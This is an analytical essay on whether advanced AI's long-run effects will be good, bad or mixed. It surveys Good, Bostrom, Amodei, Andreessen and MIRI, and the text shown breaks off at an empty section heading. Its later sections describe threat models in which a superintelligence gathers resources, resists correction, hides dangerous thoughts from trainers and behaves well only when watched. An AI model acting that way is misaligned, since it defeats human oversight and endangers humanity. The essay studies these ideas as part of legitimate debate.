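# Whether the long-run effects of advanced AI will be good, bad or mixed

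## What the question asks and what "mixed" can mean

Researchers, company heads and philosophers disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence will leave humanity better or worse off in the long run. Some expect a good future in nearly every scenario they consider likely, some expect a disaster in nearly every one, and many others answer "mixed". That word can mean at least three different things, so two people who use it may agree about very little. People's answers also depend heavily on what they compare the future with, which they often don't state.

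Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, or more; less capable systems are current AI. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. The long run begins once the upheaval of AI's arrival is over, and it may be very long. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) took from the philosopher Derek Parfit the assumption that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. He also assumed that at least a billion people could live on it at a time, which gave him a total of ten million billion human lives still to come. On that scale, a harm that lasts fifty years matters very little unless it has lasting effects, however terrible it is for the people who live through it.

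### Effects and baselines

An effect of advanced AI is a difference between the future with it and a baseline. The baseline is what would have happened without advanced AI, or if it had come later.

Suppose a disease kills half a million people a year, and an AI system finds the cure in 2040, where ordinary medicine would have found it in 2070. The effect of the AI is to prevent thirty years of deaths, about 15 million, because the disease would have ended in 2070 anyway. That is an enormous good but a small long-run effect, because by 2200 nobody has the disease with or without AI, and the only remaining difference is what the survivors and their descendants went on to do. If medicine would never have found the cure, the effect of the AI would include every death the disease would have caused after 2040. Harms should also be measured against what would have happened without AI. Unlike the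 cure, an extinction in 2040 would make a permanent difference, unless the world without AI was heading for extinction as well.

Whether AI's effects count as good or bad depends on what the future with AI is compared with. Suppose that future scores 50 on some scale of value. AI has done great harm if the future without it would have scored 80, but great good if that future would have scored 20 because a nuclear war was on its way. Some people think the future without AI would be very bad. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which implies a low baseline. If the comparison is instead with the same AI arriving thirty years later, the question is only whether haste helps or hurts.

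People easily confuse this measure with another one. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, measures the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. A future can be well worth having by that measure and still be worse than the one AI displaced. "The future will be good" and "AI will make the future better" are therefore separate forecasts, and the views below concern the second.

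An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom divides the cases into extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation with some irremediable flaw, and a good start that later developments ruin. The cases other than extinction are hard for people living through them to identify. Greaves gives the example of a worldwide totalitarian takeover with the help of AI. If what makes it an existential catastrophe is the value actually lost, people living shortly afterwards could not be certain that it was one, since the regime might yet fall. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good happening.

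Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets a more demanding goal called Friendly AI, an AI with benevolent motives that stay benevolent as it improves itself. The difference matters because an AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned with the tyrant but not benevolent toward anyone else.

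### Good in every case, or good in every respect

The uniformly good view, put exactly, is that in nearly every likely outcome the long-run future with advanced AI is better than the baseline. "Nearly every" needs a number before anyone can disagree with it, and nineteen in twenty will do. The uniformly bad view is the same sentence with "worse" in place of "better". By this standard a cheerful forecaster who allows a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe does not hold the uniformly good view at all. The mixed view belongs to people who expect substantial effects of both kinds, or who give both kinds of outcome a substantial chance. (Someone who thinks AI will make little lasting difference holds none of the three.)

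A forecast can be uniformly good, as defined above, without being good in every respect. People sometimes confuse the two, but "good in every respect" is a far stronger claim. If every likely future with AI scores +60 for health, +30 for wealth and −10 for political freedom, the total is +80 each time, so the forecast is uniformly good even though political freedom suffers. A single lasting harm would refute the stronger claim, but a forecast can include any number of harms and still be uniformly good as long as the goods outweigh them.

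Hardly anyone defends the stronger claim. Good didn't, though he had said human survival depended on the machine. In the same paper he warned of social problems and said the human race might become redundant. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had expected intelligent machines to eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and cheap robots to cause unemployment. He thought the machines would need to give useful political and economic advice, partly to make up for trouble they had caused.

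The strong form of pessimism is just as rare. Eliezer Yudkowsky is among the gloomiest public figures in this debate. Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary's requests to talk*, reports that in the film *The AI Doc* Yudkowsky advises against having more children. Yet in the 2010 paper he wrote with Shulman and others, he grants that AI smarter than humans, if appropriately designed, could help eradicate diseases, avert nuclear dangers and make lives richer. These views are consistent, because a person can think a wonderful outcome is possible but very unlikely. Such a person can even expect misaligned systems to cure a few diseases before causing disaster and still be a pessimist, because benefits that end with the human race count for little in the long run.

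### Three kinds of mixture

A forecast is mixed across outcomes when very good and very bad futures both have a substantial probability. It is mixed within one future when that future contains both large, lasting benefits and large, lasting harms, as in Good's world without disease and without enough jobs. It is mixed across dangers when AI raises some risks to humanity and lowers others; the title of a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky calls AI "a positive and negative factor in global risk". Someone can be sure that AI makes nuclear war less likely and engineered pandemics more likely without knowing which change is larger, and so without knowing whether AI raises or lowers the total risk.

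The difference between the first two is easy to lose, because an average hides it. Take a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of +100 and a 50 per cent chance of −100, and set beside it a certain future made of +50 and −50, with the baseline at zero:

- The gamble: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0
- The certain mixture: 50 − 50 = 0

The two have the same average, but they call for different responses. With the gamble, it makes sense to try to improve the odds. Moving them from 50:50 to 60:40 raises the average to +20. A reliable advance test would help even more if people could refuse to build in the bad case. They would then get +100 half the time and zero otherwise, an average of +50. So there is a strong case for tests, for delay while the tests run, and for keeping the power to stop.

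None of that helps with the certain mixture, where there is nothing left to find out and a delay only postpones the +50 and the −50 together. But people can reduce the harm by compensating those who lose, or by changing laws and institutions so that the damage is smaller. Cutting the harm from −50 to −30 also raises the total to +20. Compensation makes sense here because those who gain and those who lose live in the same world, whereas if the −100 in the gamble stands for extinction, nobody is left to pay compensation or receive it.

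The gamble and the certain mixture also differ for anyone who dislikes risk, because the gamble always ends 100 points away from its average, while the mixture's total is certain. The sums also assume that goods and harms can be measured on one scale, which some moral philosophers deny. Greaves mentions views that give a very strong priority to reducing suffering over increasing happiness; on such a view, +50 of happiness may not make up for −50 of suffering.

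Real forecasts usually combine these senses. A person might think that AI could turn out well or badly, and that even the good outcome would include some lasting losses. Both sorts of precaution would then apply.

### Not knowing, and not yet decided

A forecaster who says "50 per cent good, 50 per cent bad" may mean that the answer is already fixed but nobody knows it. Bostrom gives a fitting example, though he uses it to explain subjective risk. You stand outside a cave and cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. Either it does or it doesn't, and nothing you do outside will change that. Some questions about AI may be like this. For example, whether a given training method would produce trustworthy motives in a superintelligence could be a fact about the method that nobody has discovered yet.

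The forecaster may instead mean that the outcome depends on choices people haven't made yet. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) summarises a panel at Dartmouth College that took this view and stressed how society builds, deploys and regulates AI.

One way to tell the two apart is to ask how likely a good outcome is if the world is careful, and how likely it is if the world is careless. A forecaster who answers 90 per cent and 10 per cent, and thinks care and carelessness equally likely, puts the overall chance of a good outcome at 50 per cent. So does a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to both questions, but only the first has given a reason for care, and it is a strong one.

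Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in trying to intervene. That is true of the outcome as a whole, which includes how people respond, but not of the separate facts that feed into it. Whether the lion is in the cave is already settled, yet it still makes sense to send in a camera or stay out. When people don't know a settled fact, they have reason to investigate and to be cautious until the results come in, whereas an open choice has to be made well. Many situations involve both. In the same film, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares AI to a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it. If he is right, no single company can prevent AI from being developed, but people can still choose how to build it and what to do with it.

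### I. J. Good and the either-or picture

The idea that machine intelligence will lead to either paradise or ruin predates most of the arguments for it. Alan Turing's early warning was more one-sided. In 1951, he said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, our species should feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

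Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the either-or version in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He argued that once a machine is good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" will follow and people will hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Whether this led to Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled things, so the important step was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early views and describes it as a call for human-friendly goals.

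The 1965 paper has the famous statement of the argument, and it is short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
4. So people will have no need to invent anything after the first such machine, on condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

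The proviso matters because Good expected to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. It therefore has to be docile before anyone knows how to make it so, and if it isn't, its advice on control is worthless. He proposed, half in jest, to value the machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world someone had put at 100,000 million pounds, and added that "the sign is uncertain". The paper contains all three kinds of mixture: an outcome that could be good or bad, social problems alongside the benefits, and a machine that might save humanity from other dangers but also make humanity redundant.

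In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat observes that later writers who quote Good on the intelligence explosion usually omit both the proviso and the opening line about survival. He also reports that Good changed his mind. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a machine takeover. Good had changed his estimate of how people would behave, but not his definition of the machine, so his late pessimism was about human choices rather than hidden facts.

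Popular versions of the question are starker. Urban (2015) subtitled his essay *The AI Revolution* "Our Immortality or Extinction". In October 2016, in a speech opening a research centre in Cambridge, Stephen Hawking said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing" in human history, and that nobody could yet tell which (University of Cambridge, *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*). But he also said that AI could be the last event in the history of civilisation "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", which makes the outcome depend on people. Ten years later, the film *The AI Doc* contrasts Yudkowsky with the technology enthusiast Peter Diamandis, and its director ends by calling himself an "apocaloptimist", a blend of "apocalypse" and "optimism" (De Facto Film Reviews, *The AI Doc*).

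Hawking's speech lists autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and economic disruption, all "alongside the benefits". His line about best and worst, which follows soon after, leaves out this mixture of harms and benefits. The outcome can be limited to the best or the worst only if something pushes it to an extreme, and the usual candidate is a single superintelligence powerful enough for its aims to settle everything. Good assumed something close to this in 1962, when he guessed that the first American and Russian machines would decide to connect themselves into one. If power stays divided among many systems and owners, many middling futures are possible, including some in which people are rich and healthy but permanently unfree.

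## Arguments that the long-run effects will be good

Optimists about advanced AI mainly argue that past technologies have benefited people, that extra intelligence could achieve a great deal, that the machines will behave well, and that AI can repair the harm it causes. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, makes some version of all four arguments in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023).

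### The record of past technologies

The argument from history runs like this:

1. The major technologies of the past raised health and wealth, although people feared many of them at the time.
2. Advanced AI is another major technology.
3. So advanced AI will probably raise health and wealth too, and present fears are weak evidence against it.

The first premise is mostly right. Andreessen lists electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet as inventions that set off a panic. He says people have feared for their jobs since the mechanical loom, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever. He also claims that living standards have risen 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Incomes can't have risen that much, since ten thousand times a subsistence income of a dollar a day would be $10,000 a day, but living standards have clearly risen. Even Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable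 World Hypothesis*, calls the overall effect of invention so far overwhelmingly positive.

The part about mistaken fears is weaker. Andreessen takes his history of panics from the project Pessimists Archive. Alan Jacobs, who published a critically annotated copy of the essay, asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from an invention and, if so, where those people are in the archive. Because the archive collects false alarms, it can't show how often alarms are false. Andreessen concedes that many technologies have had bad results and that a panic may start from a legitimate concern.

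Bostrom objects that even an excellent record may owe a lot to luck. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far. In his main example, he imagines that after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. No government could keep that secret for long or confiscate all the world's glass, and extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious would destroy many cities. Humanity was lucky that a real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

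According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. "Devastation" here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it can fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

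A civilisation's survival of its past inventions is only limited evidence that it will survive future ones. Suppose, for illustration, that each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a "black ball" that destroys the civilisation. The civilisation then has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving its first hundred inventions, but only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first thousand. Its historians would see an unbroken record of success even if the risk were high, because a destroyed civilisation has no historians. If advanced AI speeds up research, both beneficial inventions ("white balls") and black balls will arrive sooner.

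Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't imply doom, because better policing and global governance could stabilise a vulnerable world, and a later invention might protect against an earlier one. Bostrom thinks a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill millions would need constant surveillance everywhere. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes for argument's sake that such inventions exist and still denies that worldwide state surveillance would help. That is a reason to reject Bostrom's remedy, but not a reason to be more optimistic about the danger.

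The second premise is weaker. Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other", which people own and control. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion defends the same idea with a history of programming. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, then in Fortran and its successors, and now anyone can instruct a computer in plain English. The essay therefore treats typing a request to a chatbot as another kind of programming.

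But no loom or car could take a general instruction and work out how to carry it out over several weeks. If advanced AI can do that, its arrival also resembles the arrival of a more capable group of people, and the record of such arrivals is grim. Bostrom notes that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals. He adds that, for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, European ships and weapons could count as a "black ball", his term for a civilization-destroying technology. An optimist can fairly reply that people will design and train AI to be helpful, which nobody did with those newcomers. However, that reply relies on AI being well behaved, and no longer on the history of earlier technologies.

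### Intelligence as the scarce input

The second argument doesn't need AI to resemble earlier inventions:

1. A shortage of intelligence is the main thing holding back progress against disease, poverty and similar problems.
2. Advanced AI will make intelligence abundant.
3. People will apply it to these problems, and the results will reach those who need them.
4. So advanced AI will solve these problems or greatly reduce them.

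Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives the most careful version. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He then asks how much such a country could achieve, using an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. In the same way, extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short. Amodei lists five things that might:

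- **Time.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments slow change down, sometimes for good reasons.
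- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence gets round these.

He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. So the first premise is more plausible over longer periods.

Amodei's case is strongest in biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, many teams could work on them at once. Amodei guesses that powerful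 AI could make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

These reasons are suggestive, not conclusive. Successful researchers also attract money, equipment and good students, so their repeated success doesn't prove that talent sets them apart. Missed connections also seem easier to spot in hindsight than they were. Clinical trials are another obstacle, but Amodei plausibly argues that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small effect takes a large study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which had a large effect, in nine months.

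Dario Amodei expects advanced AI to lead to the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

He is much less confident about the third premise. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also describes a "dream scenario" in which their economies grow by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, income per head in sub-Saharan Africa, which he puts at $2,000, would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's when he wrote. He stresses that this won't happen by default. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour the right side on peace and democracy, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance much better. Andreessen is more optimistic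 about peace, and expects AI advisers to reduce deaths in war by helping leaders make better decisions. Jacobs replies that many governments at war want to kill a lot of people, and that better advice would help them do it.

Amodei is also less optimistic than the essay's title suggests. He describes a world in which "everything goes right", and says that most people underestimate both how good the benefits and how bad the risks could be. His discussion of human limits assumes an aligned AI that won't break laws or hurt people to get results. He later wrote a companion essay about the dangers, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei therefore supports the claim that controlled AI would be very good, without claiming that people will succeed in controlling it.

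It also doesn't follow from his conclusion that AI's long-run effects will be good. His central forecast is that AI will quickly deliver what human biologists would have achieved by the end of the century anyway. Like the cure found in 2040 instead of 2070, that would be an enormous good with little effect on the long run.

Optimists can argue in several ways that AI would bring lasting benefits. AI might solve problems that people never would, or help humanity survive a disaster that would otherwise have ended progress. Early cures for ageing might also keep people alive indefinitely who would have died before human scientists found them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because showing that AI would speed up medicine isn't enough to establish any of them.

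### Discoveries so far

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is AI's best-established scientific success and is now a few years old. It won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can beat decades of careful human work on an important problem, though in a narrow field.

The strongest recent claim comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In a 2026 column for Arab News, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh cites the result as an early sign of what AI could do for science. He says a coordinated system of thousands of AI agents (programs that plan and carry out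 tasks on their own) produced a formal proof. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so readers needn't trust OpenAI's account of the reasoning, but they still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

If the proof stands, it is strong evidence that AI can do original work at the highest level. It is much weaker evidence about medicine, because most of the limits on Amodei's list, such as the time it takes for cells to grow or patients to recover, don't apply to mathematics.

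Biology offers a more direct test, but the evidence there is less clear. Anthropic set up a research group in the spring of 2026 to see whether general AI models could speed up the kind of discovery Amodei had written about. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, the company announced that its model Claude had made such a discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to the Scripps News article *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. A team of 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent then noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for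 an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Nobody yet knows what the enzyme system does. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told reporters that the results were very interesting but preliminary and didn't demonstrate gene editing. The work had not been peer reviewed. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in the company's own announcement.

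A dispute over credit followed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research, for which he had used Claude extensively, described "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his claim that his team had been sharing its work with the model. Mestre worries that this work became training data, which Anthropic denies. Some mathematicians have raised similar concerns about OpenAI's result.

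Anthropic says its agents reached a promising lead independently and very fast, but Mestre suspects that they partly recovered something people had already found. Even if Anthropic is right, the gain over the baseline may be small, because a human team seems to have been close to publishing the same thing. That team was using Claude too, which makes the baseline less clear. The case also fits Amodei's list of limits quite well, since the agents shortened the search to less than a day, but the slow laboratory work of finding out what the enzymes do has still to be done.

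### Whether capable machines will behave well

The benefits Amodei describes depend on AI systems doing what people want. Optimists give three reasons to expect this, though they are not entirely consistent with one another.

The first argument is that AI has no wants. Andreessen argues that AI is mathematics and code, that evolution never shaped it to fight for survival, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. The Persuasion essay also rejects the idea that such systems will "grow their own goals". Both are right that an AI needn't share the human hunger for status or survival. But a system can steer towards a target without being alive, as a guided missile does. The important questions are whether a system reliably chooses actions that lead to some result, and whether its makers intended that result. Agents that can pursue an open-ended search for 21 hours already choose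 actions in this way to some degree.

Even if Andreessen is right that AI has no aims of its own, its effects won't necessarily be good, because they will depend on the people who use it. Jacobs notes a tension in the essay, where Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor and later insists that AI is only code. If code can't be malicious because it has no motives, then it can't be compassionate for the same reason.

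The second reason is commercial. Companies test their systems before selling them, and customers avoid products that cheat them or break things, so well-behaved AI should drive out the rest. Andreessen makes an argument of this kind about prices: AI companies will sell cheaply to everyone because they are greedy, with no need for generosity. Extended to behaviour, the argument has real force, and it probably explains much of the improvement in ordinary products. But it depends on three further assumptions:

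- Buyers want behaviour that is good for everyone. Car buyers pay for airbags that protect their own families, but much less readily for cleaner exhaust. A secret police force will want an AI that is loyal to the secret police.
- Makers and buyers can recognise bad behaviour. They can only select for what they observe, so a system that behaves well whenever someone is checking will pass as easily as one that always behaves well. The Persuasion essay points out that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works. That helps, provided the displayed reasoning is what actually produces the answer.
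- Good behaviour in weak systems carries over to powerful ones. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could learn from each crash. An industry can't learn from a failure that nobody survives.

An optimist can reply that weaker systems will fail first, in ways that people can survive and study. This is plausible for faults that show up early, but less reassuring about faults that appear only once a system is powerful enough to avoid correction.

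The third reason is that greater intelligence brings better values. Rafizadeh argues that people project their own lust for power onto machines. Humans evolved amid scarcity and tribal conflict, and an artificial mind need not inherit the traits that resulted. He writes that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and that a far greater intelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating. He offers this as a possibility and says that catastrophe is also possible.

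The standard objection is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in 2012. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at working out how to get results. A brilliant chemist can use the same knowledge to make a medicine or a poison, and learning more chemistry won't change which one she wants to make. A superintelligence could understand human suffering perfectly without caring about it. People understand the pain of animals better than any other species does, yet they raise and kill tens of billions of chickens a year.

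Rafizadeh avoids part of this objection by using "intelligence" in what he acknowledges is an unusual sense. But if his definition includes kindness, AI companies might build something extremely capable that doesn't meet it, and the danger would remain. His point about evolution also weakens his argument, because evolution gave people sympathy and love for their children as well as cruelty, and a machine need not inherit those either. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who suggests building "maternal instincts" into AI, which would be unnecessary if intelligence produced kindness by itself.

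His claim that cooperation benefits those who cooperate is true of rough equals, who can reward and punish each other. A vastly more powerful machine would gain much less from keeping its promises to people.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals are possible, so it can't show that a dangerous goal is likely. Developers train their systems on human writing and reward helpful behaviour, which may well produce something close to ordinary decency. Some philosophers also think that anyone who understands a moral truth has some motivation to act on it. If they are right, and if machines can have that kind of understanding, a superintelligence would have at least some motive to be good, though other motives could outweigh it. Optimists can therefore reasonably argue that good values are achievable, and perhaps likely, but not that intelligence guarantees them.

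### Remedies from the same source

The fourth argument is that AI will do harm but can also prevent or repair most of the damage it makes possible. Its premises are that any ability that helps an attacker also helps a defender, and that defenders will get that ability and use it in time. I. J. Good's hope that machines would give useful political advice was an early, modest version of this argument.

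Andreessen agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. For instance, engineers can counter fake videos by building systems that let cameras and the people speaking sign genuine ones cryptographically. The Persuasion essay gives the example of engineered viruses. AI could help someone design one, but the same AI could help develop a vaccine, perhaps even a universal one that also works against natural diseases, and a ban on advanced AI would prevent both uses.

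The first premise is often true. The second is harder to defend, and Amodei's list of limits shows why. Unlike someone who releases a virus, vaccine makers need regulatory approval, trial volunteers, public trust and factories. Developing a COVID vaccine in nine months was very fast, and Amodei thinks two would have been possible, but a contagious virus can spread around the world in less time than that. So equal access to intelligence doesn't make attackers and defenders equal. Bostrom adds that there may be no technology that protects against some weapons, possibly including nuclear ones.

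Jacobs asks who will pay for the defences, since Andreessen distrusts most government involvement in AI. The criticism is a little unfair, because Andreessen does want governments to work with companies on defence. But Jacobs is right that progress in one field doesn't make up for misery in another, at least for the people who suffer it.

The argument is weakest where the harm comes from AI itself. If people can't tell whether their most capable system is trustworthy, they can't rely on it for a remedy. They could use weaker systems that they trust more, or have several systems check one another, and that might work if the systems don't share the same faults. No remedy helps after extinction, so a defence against it has to work the first time.

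### Good on average, or good in nearly every outcome

Together, the four arguments make a weaker case than they may seem to, because they are not all independent. The benefits Amodei describes and the remedies Andreessen describes both require AI that does what people want, so both would fail without such AI.

These arguments still make a serious case that most outcomes will be good. The historical record gives a weak reason to expect this. The argument from intelligence is the strongest of the four because it is supported by clear mechanisms and some early results. Commercial pressure and defensive uses of AI make good outcomes more likely still. Together, the four arguments could justify expecting AI to be good on average, but only if some of the gains last and bad outcomes are rare enough given how bad they are. Suppose AI has an 85 per cent chance of an outcome worth +100 and a 15 per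 cent chance of one worth −100. The average is +70. If the bad outcome is instead worth −1,000, because it destroys nearly everything people could have had, the average falls to −65.

None of the four arguments shows that the long-run effects have at least a 95 per cent chance of being good. Only the strongest form of the third could, because every superintelligence would be benevolent if intelligence guaranteed good values, but even Rafizadeh doesn't claim that it does. The weaker forms allow for human tyranny as well as technical failure. If there were a 95 per cent chance of controlling advanced AI, and a 95 per cent chance that the people in control would then use it well, the chance of both would be only about 90 per cent. Andreessen says that the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance in it and spreads authoritarian control around the world. Unless he thinks the chance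 of this is below 5 per cent, he doesn't hold the uniformly good view either.

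## Arguments that the long-run effects will be bad

Andreessen fears that the wrong people will control advanced AI, but the best-known pessimists think that nobody will control it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay mainly by their colleague Rob Bensinger, argues for the same conclusion. In it, MIRI's research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

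*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route to disaster, one that doesn't require AI to disobey anyone. People hand their work over to AI because it does the work better, which leaves the economy and the state with little incentive to look after them. The two arguments share few premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

### The argument from misaligned superintelligence

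The book and the essay arrange their material differently, but both rely on four premises:

1. Present training methods don't give developers precise control over a system's goals, so a superintelligence made with them would very probably have goals that nobody intended.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so such a system would gather resources and resist correction.
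3. A superintelligence in conflict with humanity would win.
4. Nobody could repair the first failure of this kind.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods, everyone dies.

The argument doesn't require machines to have feelings such as hatred. MIRI counts a system as goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board when it defends its pieces, sets traps and changes its plan after an opponent blocks it.

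### Control over goals

Developers build a large AI model by training it rather than writing it line by line. They set up a mathematical structure with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic process changes those numbers until the model's outputs score well. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a critical review of the book, Kraus (2025) explains that engineers can read ordinary software, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and work out what behaviour they encode. Training selects for what a model does, and developers have to infer the reasons for its behaviour. MIRI notes that a model can give the approved answers on an ethics test without sharing the values of the people who set the test.

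MIRI divides the problem of aligning AI in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue. This is hard because people care about many things, and a system that pursues only some of them may sacrifice the rest. Inner alignment means getting the system to adopt the chosen goal. MIRI considers this the more fundamental difficulty and thinks AI developers can't yet do it.

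Both works compare AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored only traits that helped humans leave descendants, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food because that taste once led them to good nutrition. People can now satisfy the same taste with ice cream, without getting good nutrition. Similarly, training may give an AI system aims that make it helpful only under training conditions. A superintelligence could then find ways to satisfy those aims without helping anyone.

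*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this step the crux of the book and finds it barely justified. The best reason for doubt comes from Kraus, who points out that no engineer supervised evolution. AI developers can pause training, look at the results, add clever test cases and make changes, and they have to sell a useful product that complies with the law. Evolution also didn't miss its target completely. Most people love their children and want to go on living, even if many use contraception. An AI that missed by a similar margin might be strange but not deadly.

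MIRI replies that engineers can check only behaviour. If they train a model to stop showing dangerous thoughts, they may just teach it to hide them. Good behaviour under supervision is also weak evidence of how a model would behave with real power, just as watching a politician play a board game wouldn't reveal whether he would abuse high office. This reply shows that developers could miss a bad goal, but the book's argument depends on the stronger claim that training usually produces one, which the reply doesn't establish. Evolution is a single example of a rather different process, so we can't use it to estimate how far a model's goals would typically be from the intended ones.

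Kraus thinks the most important reason for optimism is that AI could speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to solve alignment on its own would already be too intelligent and too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle range of systems capable enough to produce useful ideas and aligned well enough not to kill anyone.

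### From a wrong goal to a dangerous one

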